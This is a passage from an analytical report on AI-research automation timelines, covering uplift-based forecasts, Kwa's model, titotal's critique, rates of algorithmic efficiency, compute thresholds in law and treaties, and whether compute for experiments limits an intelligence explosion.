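With this method, the forecast depends much less on the uplift required for an Automated Coder. The full AI Futures Model implies a requirement of 32, and using that figure instead of 20 makes the forecast date less than four months later. How much AI helps today is a greater source of uncertainty. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. If Kokotajlo's other estimates stay the same, the Automated Coder would arrive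 in spring 2030 with a present uplift of 1.04, in May 2029 with 1.2, and in September 2027 with 4.

The doubling time is also hard to estimate. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. That would not affect the doubling time if they exaggerated the gain by the same factor in both surveys, but the surveys are not directly comparable. The earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months partly to defer to other researchers who thought the trend was slower.

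In the full model, the forecasters fit the S-curve of coding automation to the current uplift and how fast it is rising. The curve determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, so they don't have to choose a required time horizon.

The third method relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, they assume it will grow more slowly from now on, by a factor of five to seven a year.

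All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, because he had chosen the inputs without working out the results. But the methods use the same projections of compute and staff, and the same people estimated what an Automated Coder would require in each, so the methods are not independent. AI Futures Project acknowledged that the forecasters might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

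The forecasters combined the methods, giving uplift the most weight, then adjusted the result using their judgement. These are their dates for the Automated Coder as of August 2026.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
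| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Kokotajlo moved his forecast a month earlier because events had unfolded at roughly 75% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Halstead lowered the model's probability for 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland again allowed extra time for errors and data shortages. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts again in November 2026.

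The medians in the table differ by about two years, while the 90% dates differ by about 40. The forecasters roughly agree on what happens if present trends continue, but they disagree much more about how likely the trends are to break and how long the delay would be if they did.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa built his model for METR because he thought the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, was too complicated and too sensitive to time horizon. His has eight parameters and does not use time horizon at all. It consists of two equations:

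dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_half))

L is human research labour, C is compute and S is software efficiency, so C × S is effective compute. The second equation is the S-curve from the first section, with the same f, v and E_half, written using σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The first equation gives the rate at which software improves. People again do only the tasks that AI cannot, so the labour available for each of those tasks is L / (1 − f). The exponents α and ζ determine how much research speeds up with more labour and compute, while β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which raises f and so speeds up work on software.

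Kwa chose the inputs from other models and by asking around.

| Input | Value or range |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| 1/v, how much effective compute further automation takes | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labour's share of research inputs, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
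| β, how fast improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

He ran the model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from these ranges. The median date for 99% automation was 2032. By 2035, research output in most runs was between 300 and 3,000 times its starting level.

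Several of Kwa's assumptions delay this date: AI never automates all of the research, doublings of capability never get easier, and progress on one task cannot make up for a lack of progress on another. Another assumption makes it earlier. The first equation multiplies labour by compute, so enough compute can overcome any shortage of labour. The AI Futures Model, by contrast, limits how far compute alone can speed up research.

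A simplified calculation shows which inputs matter most. Suppose AI could do 35% of research tasks in January 2026, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and automation does not speed up software progress. The second equation implies that

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E_half)^v

Going from 35% to 99% raises the odds, p/(1 − p), from 0.54 to 99, a 184-fold increase. Effective compute must therefore rise by a factor of 184^(1/v). If it grows 13-fold per year, this takes (1/v) × log(184) / log(13) years.

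| 1/v | Effective compute at 99% automation, relative to January 2026 | 90% automated | 99% automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2,500 times | August 2027 | early 2029 |
| 2.5 | 460,000 times | September 2028 | early 2031 |
| 4.2 | 3.2 billion times | August 2030 | mid-2034 |

The required compute varies by a factor of more than a million, but the dates are only five and a half years apart because effective compute is growing quickly. The starting share affects the date less. With 1/v at 2.5, starting at 25% instead of 35% moves 99% automation to mid-2031, and starting at 50% moves it to mid-2030.

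Kwa's own runs also include the speed-up from automation, which makes the date earlier, and the slower growth of compute after 2029, which makes it later. He found that the date depends mainly on 1/v and β, and concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

That conclusion is probably too confident. A member of AI Futures Project objected that the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that he was less certain overall than its output suggested. One cause is that no run can use a value outside the fixed range for each input. With 1/v at 6, for example, the simplified calculation would give 2038.

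Kwa's S-curve is also closely related to Kokotajlo's uplift method. Uplift in Kwa's model is 1 / (1 − f), so uplift minus 1 equals f / (1 − f). By the formula above, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially whenever effective compute does, and Kokotajlo assumes the same exponential growth. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, uplift minus 1 doubles about every 3.2/v months. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months therefore corresponds to a 1/v of about 1.5, at the fast end of Kwa's range. The slow end implies a doubling time of nearly 14 months. Some difference is expected because Kokotajlo's estimate covers only coding, while Kwa's covers all AI research.

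This disagreement is unusually easy to test because, over a year, the gain from AI would grow about fivefold with a 5-month doubling time but less than twofold with a 14-month one. Kwa suggests estimating v through repeated uplift studies.

Such studies would still not show whether the S-curve keeps its shape. Kwa chose it because it was simple and because it seemed reasonable that each step in capability would automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. But he had to extrapolate from a level at which AI did at most half the tasks to one at which it does 99%. If the last tasks differ from the earlier ones, for example because they involve deciding which problems are worth studying, a date extrapolated from early progress could be badly wrong. Kwa thought he could not usefully test the model on data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little research by then.

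### Titotal's critique and the replies

The most thorough criticism of these methods is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), which predates the AI Futures Model. In it, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examines both the reasoning and the code behind the *AI 2027* forecast.

The criticism focused mainly on accelerating growth in time horizon. In the version titotal examined, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon does not affect this total, so an AI that could manage only nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. The forecasters also treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

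The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily a horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. This answers the nanosecond example, but it also means that a forecaster has to know where today's systems lie on the curve, which the available data could not show. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other only a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit, but still thought acceleration likely and said they should have given it more than the 45% probability they had used.

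Another objection concerned how much AI assistance speeds up research. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research had been much slower in 2022 than in 2025, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The forecasters traced the discrepancy to a bug in their code, and correcting it pushed the forecast back by about nine months. They also addressed problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and made some smaller improvements of their own. Together, these changes moved the median date for a superhuman coder with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

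The December model replaced the faulty parts and treated d as uncertain, but it remained just as sensitive to the shape of the curve. Kwa found that changing d alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Setting d to 1 gives 2049 with Lifland's inputs but 2034 with Kokotajlo's, probably in large part because Kokotajlo required a horizon of three years instead of 125. Changing d has a larger effect here than in the simplified table above because compute growth slows in the 2030s, so any doublings left by then take much longer.

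Titotal also argued that people should not base life decisions on models with so little conceptual or empirical support. The forecasters answered that people have to plan for the future of AI anyway, and that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. This is a good defence of building the models, but it does not make their medians precise. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median for the Automated Coder forward by about two years, which is as large as the difference between their August dates.

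## The case that better algorithms keep moving the threshold

Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given ability, so a threshold set in FLOP goes out of date. Suppose that training an AI to do research would take 10^29 FLOP with today's algorithms, that the largest run so far used 10^26, and that the largest run grows 2.6-fold a year. If algorithms never improved, a developer would reach 10^29 in 7.2 years. If better algorithms cut the requirement 2.7-fold a year, the largest run would be big enough after about 3.5 years, at 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If they cut it sixfold a year, that would happen after 2.5 years, at about 10^27 FLOP. In both cases, a developer could train the AI years before any run reached 10^29 FLOP.

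Forecasters use effective compute to account for better algorithms. Analysts can count chips, but they have to infer software efficiency from how capable models are and how much compute went into them. An error in either figure also skews the efficiency estimate and the predicted date when self-improvement could begin. If the efficiency estimate is uncertain enough, a threshold in effective FLOP adds little to a plain extrapolation of capability.

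### How fast the requirement falls

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists two such measurements. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. For image classification, the compute needed halved every nine months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. The language-model figure covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, so it misses later gains from reinforcement learning.

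Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability more broadly. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks put all the models on one scale, on which GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. They then related capability C to training FLOP F:

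C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Estimating k within three families of Llama models helps separate the two, because the models in a family share algorithms and data and differ mainly in scale. The average estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

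The leading models were gaining about 0.55 units a year in total, so better algorithms supplied a little over half of that. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithms' share of overall progress higher, at perhaps 60% or 80%. Ho and colleagues also give a formula for converting capability into METR's time horizons, which implies that horizons would triple every year even if training compute stopped growing.

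The sixfold rate is very uncertain because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold rate, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold rate. A lower k implies a higher rate because if compute adds less capability, algorithms must have contributed more to the progress that occurred. Across all three model families, the estimates range from no progress to 50-fold a year. The central estimate also rises to ninefold if one follows the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, since some developers reach the frontier by using a lot of compute with mediocre algorithms.

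Estimates are much higher when they measure catch-up, the fall in compute that later models need to match an earlier model's ability. From 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed for a given score on a widely used index of ten benchmarks fell about 16-fold a year at the median score level, and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average of the levels. These averages are rough because the rates at single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and each was estimated from a handful of models.

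Catch-up is faster partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and the small model's compute total leaves out the FLOP that went into the stronger model. (Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models.) Later models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Some developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks, in which case part of the measured progress is not real.

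| What stays fixed | Yearly fall in training compute | Range | What 10^27 FLOP shrinks to in two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Capability, following the most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Capability, following the best algorithms | 9-fold | 3 to 40 | 10^25 |
| Benchmark index score, catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 30,000, by score level | 4 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 |

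Forecasting when AI will first be able to do research requires one of the rates for leading models. The catch-up rates help estimate how soon other developers could then build a system that can do the same with less hardware.

### Anthropic's training runs

In December 2026 Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Public estimates had typically been too high. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his explanation that algorithms account for most recent gains, which makes total training compute a much poorer guide to ability than pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. He still calls compute perhaps the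 most important resource for AI research, since developers need so much of it to run experiments and generate training data.

Some outside figures were much higher. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. In a reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he explained why that might have been too high. He now guesses that Anthropic used the equivalent of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips instead of 50,000, and a more precise number format in which each chip performs half as many operations per second. Each change halves the estimate, so together they cut it fourfold.

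Anthropic did not give figures for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks the largest ones, which Anthropic sells as Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. Even so, the disclosure is strong evidence that rankings by compute and by capability no longer match. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. A year or more later, Anthropic was advancing the frontier with some models that used less.

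An error in the level of training compute mostly cancels out in forecasts that start from current systems. If Crox's figure for the AI systems of late 2024 is four times too high, his requirement is too, and the ratio between them is unchanged. The error does not cancel in forecasts that compare an outside estimate of today's largest training run with a requirement derived from the brain. Using a quarter of the estimated compute as the starting point makes the forecast date about six months later if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and 15 months later if it grows threefold.

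A more serious problem is that forecasters may have attributed software gains to hardware. Suppose effective compute grew 200-fold in two years. If outsiders think training runs grew 20-fold, they will attribute the remaining tenfold to software, or 3.2-fold a year. If the runs grew only fivefold, software contributed 40-fold, or 6.3-fold a year. Both estimates fit the past growth, but they imply different dates once hardware slows down. If training runs then grow 1.5-fold a year while software keeps its pace, the next thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 4.4 years under the first estimate and 3.1 years under the second.

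The published rates of algorithmic progress may contain the same error. If Ho and colleagues' data overstated training compute fourfold for only the newest models, the formula above would understate b for those models by 0.23 units, or about nine months of algorithmic progress at the rate they measured. Their data end before the models Kaplan described, so the size of any such error is unknown. But if the data overstated the compute of recent runs, the estimate of sixfold a year would be too low.

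### Gains that appear only at scale

If software improved independently of hardware, Kaplan's figures would imply that data centres and power supply are a poor guide to when self-improvement could begin. The main objection is that many new algorithms help only in large training runs, so software progress partly depends on compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Suppose this design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If the saving rises smoothly in between, it is about 1.8-fold at 10^22. A developer that adopts the design when its runs use 10^22 FLOP, and later scales up to 10^25, sees the saving grow from 1.8-fold to fourfold although nobody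 has improved the design. An analyst who looks only at the end will credit algorithms with the whole fourfold gain, even though the saving would have stayed at 1.8-fold without the extra compute.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that this has happened on a large scale. To explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, they swapped out components of a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the move from LSTMs to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. Even with published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, the total was below 100.

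They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and confirmed that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and combined them with their other results:

| Source of the gain | Saving at 2023 scale |
| --- | --- |
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
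| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two savings grow with the size of the run, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the decade of algorithmic progress might have cut the compute needed only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware over the same period.

The result also shows how much a measured rate depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. If training runs keep growing 4.1-fold a year, the advantage of a mixture-of-experts Transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything. According to Gundlach and colleagues, its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. If training runs grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same curve implies that the advantage over the LSTM would grow by about 15% a year.

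That means dates still depend partly on hardware. In the earlier example, software would not have kept improving 6.3-fold a year after hardware slowed down, so the thousandfold increase would take longer than 3.1 years. It is hard to say how much longer from this evidence, because the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and the 352-fold figure is extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, so it is a weak guide to the algorithms behind the Claude models of 2026. Its total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate it was meant to explain, though that estimate may itself be too high. Gundlach and colleagues mention an argument by Whitfill that the estimate could be off by about a factor of ten.

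Davidson accepts that scale-dependent algorithms make a software intelligence explosion less likely. Compute stays roughly constant in such an explosion, so new algorithms would not gain value from larger training runs. Estimates of r, the measure of returns to software research, are therefore too high when they are based on past progress. But he thinks the error is small, because AI companies probably compare each new model with their own recent algorithms instead of those of a decade ago. The recent algorithms already include the Transformer, so its growing advantage does not affect the result.

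He illustrates the correction with a company that trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another on 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the company records a 3.3-fold gain. To measure the gain without extra compute, it should train a model on 10^25 FLOP with the new algorithms and estimate how much compute the old ones would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

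The reasoning is convincing, but the effect in these numbers is not small. On a logarithmic scale, the gain falls by about a quarter. Reducing Forethought's estimate of 1.2 for r by the same proportion gives about 0.9, below the level at which progress keeps accelerating. If mixture of experts were the only scale-dependent algorithm, tripling the compute would inflate the measured gain by only 13%, and r would be about 1.1. Davidson stresses that he made the numbers up, and he asks companies to publish the real ones. Until they do, his conclusion depends on a guess about how they measure progress. Estimates of r based on long runs of public data would need a larger correction, because they compare algorithms across much greater changes in scale.

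### Legal thresholds

Legal compute thresholds don't account for better software, so they go out of date in the same way. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the duties for such models have applied since August 2025. In the United States, the federal AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 FLOP to decide which models to control, but the government withdrew it in May 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state that has enacted a frontier AI law. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25. EconoTimes reports Sacks's objection that such a low cutoff could burden smaller developers.

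These thresholds could soon cover many models. In spring 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Steady growth between Epoch's dates would give roughly 120 at the end of 2028, or 30 to 280 under its conservative and aggressive scenarios. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the counts above 10^26 will be lower than projected, since developers can now reach the frontier without such large training runs.

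Regulators therefore have reasons to move a threshold in opposite directions. To keep the number of covered models manageable, they have to raise it as training runs grow. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's main scenario, a threshold of 10^26 would rise to 2 × 10^27 in two years. To keep catching models of the same ability, they have to lower it as algorithms improve, to about 3 × 10^24 over the same two years at Ho and colleagues' central rate. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends updating the threshold and adding other measures, but no update can serve both purposes.

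Legislators chose training compute because larger training runs have tended to produce broader abilities, including dangerous ones such as automated hacking. SB 53 uses compute to decide which companies must publish their safety practices, so that the state can gather evidence about risks. Neither purpose has much to do with self-improvement. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement among the new challenges that California still has to respond to.

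A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP may also not be much use for research, while a more efficient model below that threshold can speed research up. Grok-3 crossed the threshold in early 2025, when AI did far less of the work in AI research than it does now. By October 2026, METR had found a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, where most of that year's releases were below the threshold, though the company's internal models may have been above it. Training compute also doesn't show how many copies of a model a developer runs, or whether those copies answer customers or design experiments.

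### Treaty limits

Some proposals for slowing AI internationally would have governments monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. One of them, Plan A, would also require developers to publish their algorithmic advances. By backslashN's account, publication would be safe because nobody could use the new algorithms without a monitored cluster. But algorithms would keep improving, so the monitored projects would have to finish their work before smaller, hidden clusters became dangerous. After seeing Kaplan's figures, backslashN wondered whether smaller clusters were already close to that point.

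An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 of them for 100 days. If the compute needed for the same ability falls sixfold in a year, about 4,800 chips are enough. At the lower of the catch-up rates, 16-fold a year, about 1,800 are enough after one year and little more than 100 after two. The catch-up rate applies to a hidden project because it only has to repeat what others have done, and publishing every advance would make that easier. Treaty members would therefore have to set a fixed limit far below the runs that worry them, or lower the limit repeatedly and find ever smaller clusters.

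Nesov replied that the danger depends on the compute needed for the most dangerous abilities, not on what a typical Claude model used. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods developed since then cut the requirement by a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26. The correction is fair, but both of his inputs are guesses, and if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a factor of three amounts to only about seven months of progress. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed and that any pause would have to be shorter.

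## The case that compute for experiments sets the pace

If developers can stay at the frontier without record-size training runs, forecasters could track the compute available for research instead of the size of the largest run. On this view, AI research moves faster when a company can run more experiments, and no single training run marks the start of self-improvement.

The supply of chips could matter most once AI can do the research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, if expert-level AI takes about as much compute to run as today's systems, one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. But the AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and they might spend most of their time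 waiting for results.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists would treat this as a question about a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one:

Q = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Q is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is labour (human or AI) and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour adds less and less until research effort reaches a ceiling. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

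Suppose labour and compute have equal weight and both start at 1, so research effort is also 1. Labour then rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, it rises to only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |
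| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Debates about compute bottlenecks often focus on whether σ is above or below 1, but the table shows that how far below 1 it is also matters. If σ is 0.5, a company would hit the ceiling on its speed-up almost at once, whereas at 0.9 it would see an enormous speed-up long before reaching the ceiling.

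The ceiling also rises in proportion to compute. If σ is 0.5 and AI labour is abundant, a company can triple its research effort by tripling its experiment compute, but it would gain almost nothing from tripling its AI workforce. The growth of chips and data centres would then predict the pace of AI research quite well, though the size of the largest training run would not.

### Opposite answers from the same four companies

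Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how research compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to labour. The data cover 27 company-years, because three of the four companies did not exist for the whole period.

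In their first version, the input is FLOP. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour alone would raise research effort about 35-fold.

In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

E = x × research compute / training compute

Here x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If research and training compute are equal, a company has enough compute for one full-scale experiment. If experiments a thousandth of that size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand of them. When research and training compute both grow tenfold, E does not change. In this version, the estimated elasticity, σ, is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable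 from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two versions reach different conclusions because one treats companies as buying FLOP and the other treats them as buying near-frontier experiments. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. Over the same period, companies spent a rising share of their research budgets on compute. Companies shift spending towards the input that is getting cheaper if compute and researchers are substitutes, and towards the one that is getting more expensive if they are complements. The rising share therefore supports substitutes if researchers need FLOP, and complements if they need near-frontier experiments.

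The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no historical data on research compute, so they took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They therefore calculated research compute from training compute and then used training compute to explain it, so the second version's very close fit is little evidence for it.

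The first result is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. Under a different calculation, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, so a condition that requires σ to be above 1 would no longer hold. Labour still replaces compute fairly easily at 0.89, and in that sense the paper is right to describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar.

### What past innovations cost

The experiments that led to today's algorithms are further evidence of how large experiments must be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It uses the original papers to estimate how many FLOP the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

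Many algorithmic advances came from experiments that used little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could repeat them in about 28 hours. Yet the move to the Transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues found between 2012 and 2023. Most of the Transformer's value appeared only in much larger runs.

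Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP to develop. Some were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers knew the result would be the same without training a model. These innovations can still require many chips at once. For example, researchers tested ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. A cap on total FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The treaties discussed in the previous section could therefore set a limit low enough to prevent a dangerous training run and still leave plenty of room to improve the algorithms that make smaller runs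 dangerous.

But Barnett counts a small refinement and the Transformer equally, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. His figures also leave out failed experiments and many of the later tests that showed an idea still worked at scale. A company that has to try a hundred ideas to find one that works needs far more compute than the paper about the successful idea reports. However, researchers with fewer chips would probably have designed experiments that needed less compute.

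The trend in his data bears more directly on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Among innovations that took a significant number of FLOP, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year. It should have risen as fast as training compute, which grew four- to fivefold a year, if useful experiments had to keep pace with the largest models, but it need not have risen at all if experiments of a fixed size were enough. The observed growth is roughly midway between the two, though researchers may have used more compute just because they had more.

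If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. An experiment using 10^24 FLOP would still use only a hundredth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP training run.

### When the feedback loop sustains itself

The elasticity of substitution determines how much research speeds up when AI labour becomes abundant. Whether it then keeps accelerating depends on r, the measure of returns to research from the first section. The formula there leaves out experiments, which Whitfill and Wu include by writing the growth of software efficiency A as

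dA/dt = θ × A^φ × Q^λ

where θ is a constant, φ measures how existing progress affects the search for further improvements, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. AI labour grows in proportion to A, while compute is fixed. The condition for an explosion then depends on σ:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | In terms of r |
| --- | --- | --- |
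| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | λ / (1 − φ) > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 | (1 − γ) × λ / (1 − φ) > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | r does not matter |

In the last case, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if improvements become easier to find as software advances. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. An estimate of r is therefore useful only to someone who already believes that σ is at least 1, or that AI can get around a shortage of experiments.

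Forethought assumes that σ is exactly 1. Its estimate of 1.2 for r, cited in the first section, comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which starts with an estimate for image recognition, where the data are best, and adjusts it five times.

| Step | r after the step |
| --- | --- |
| Gain in training efficiency per doubling of researchers in image recognition | 1.4 |
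| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
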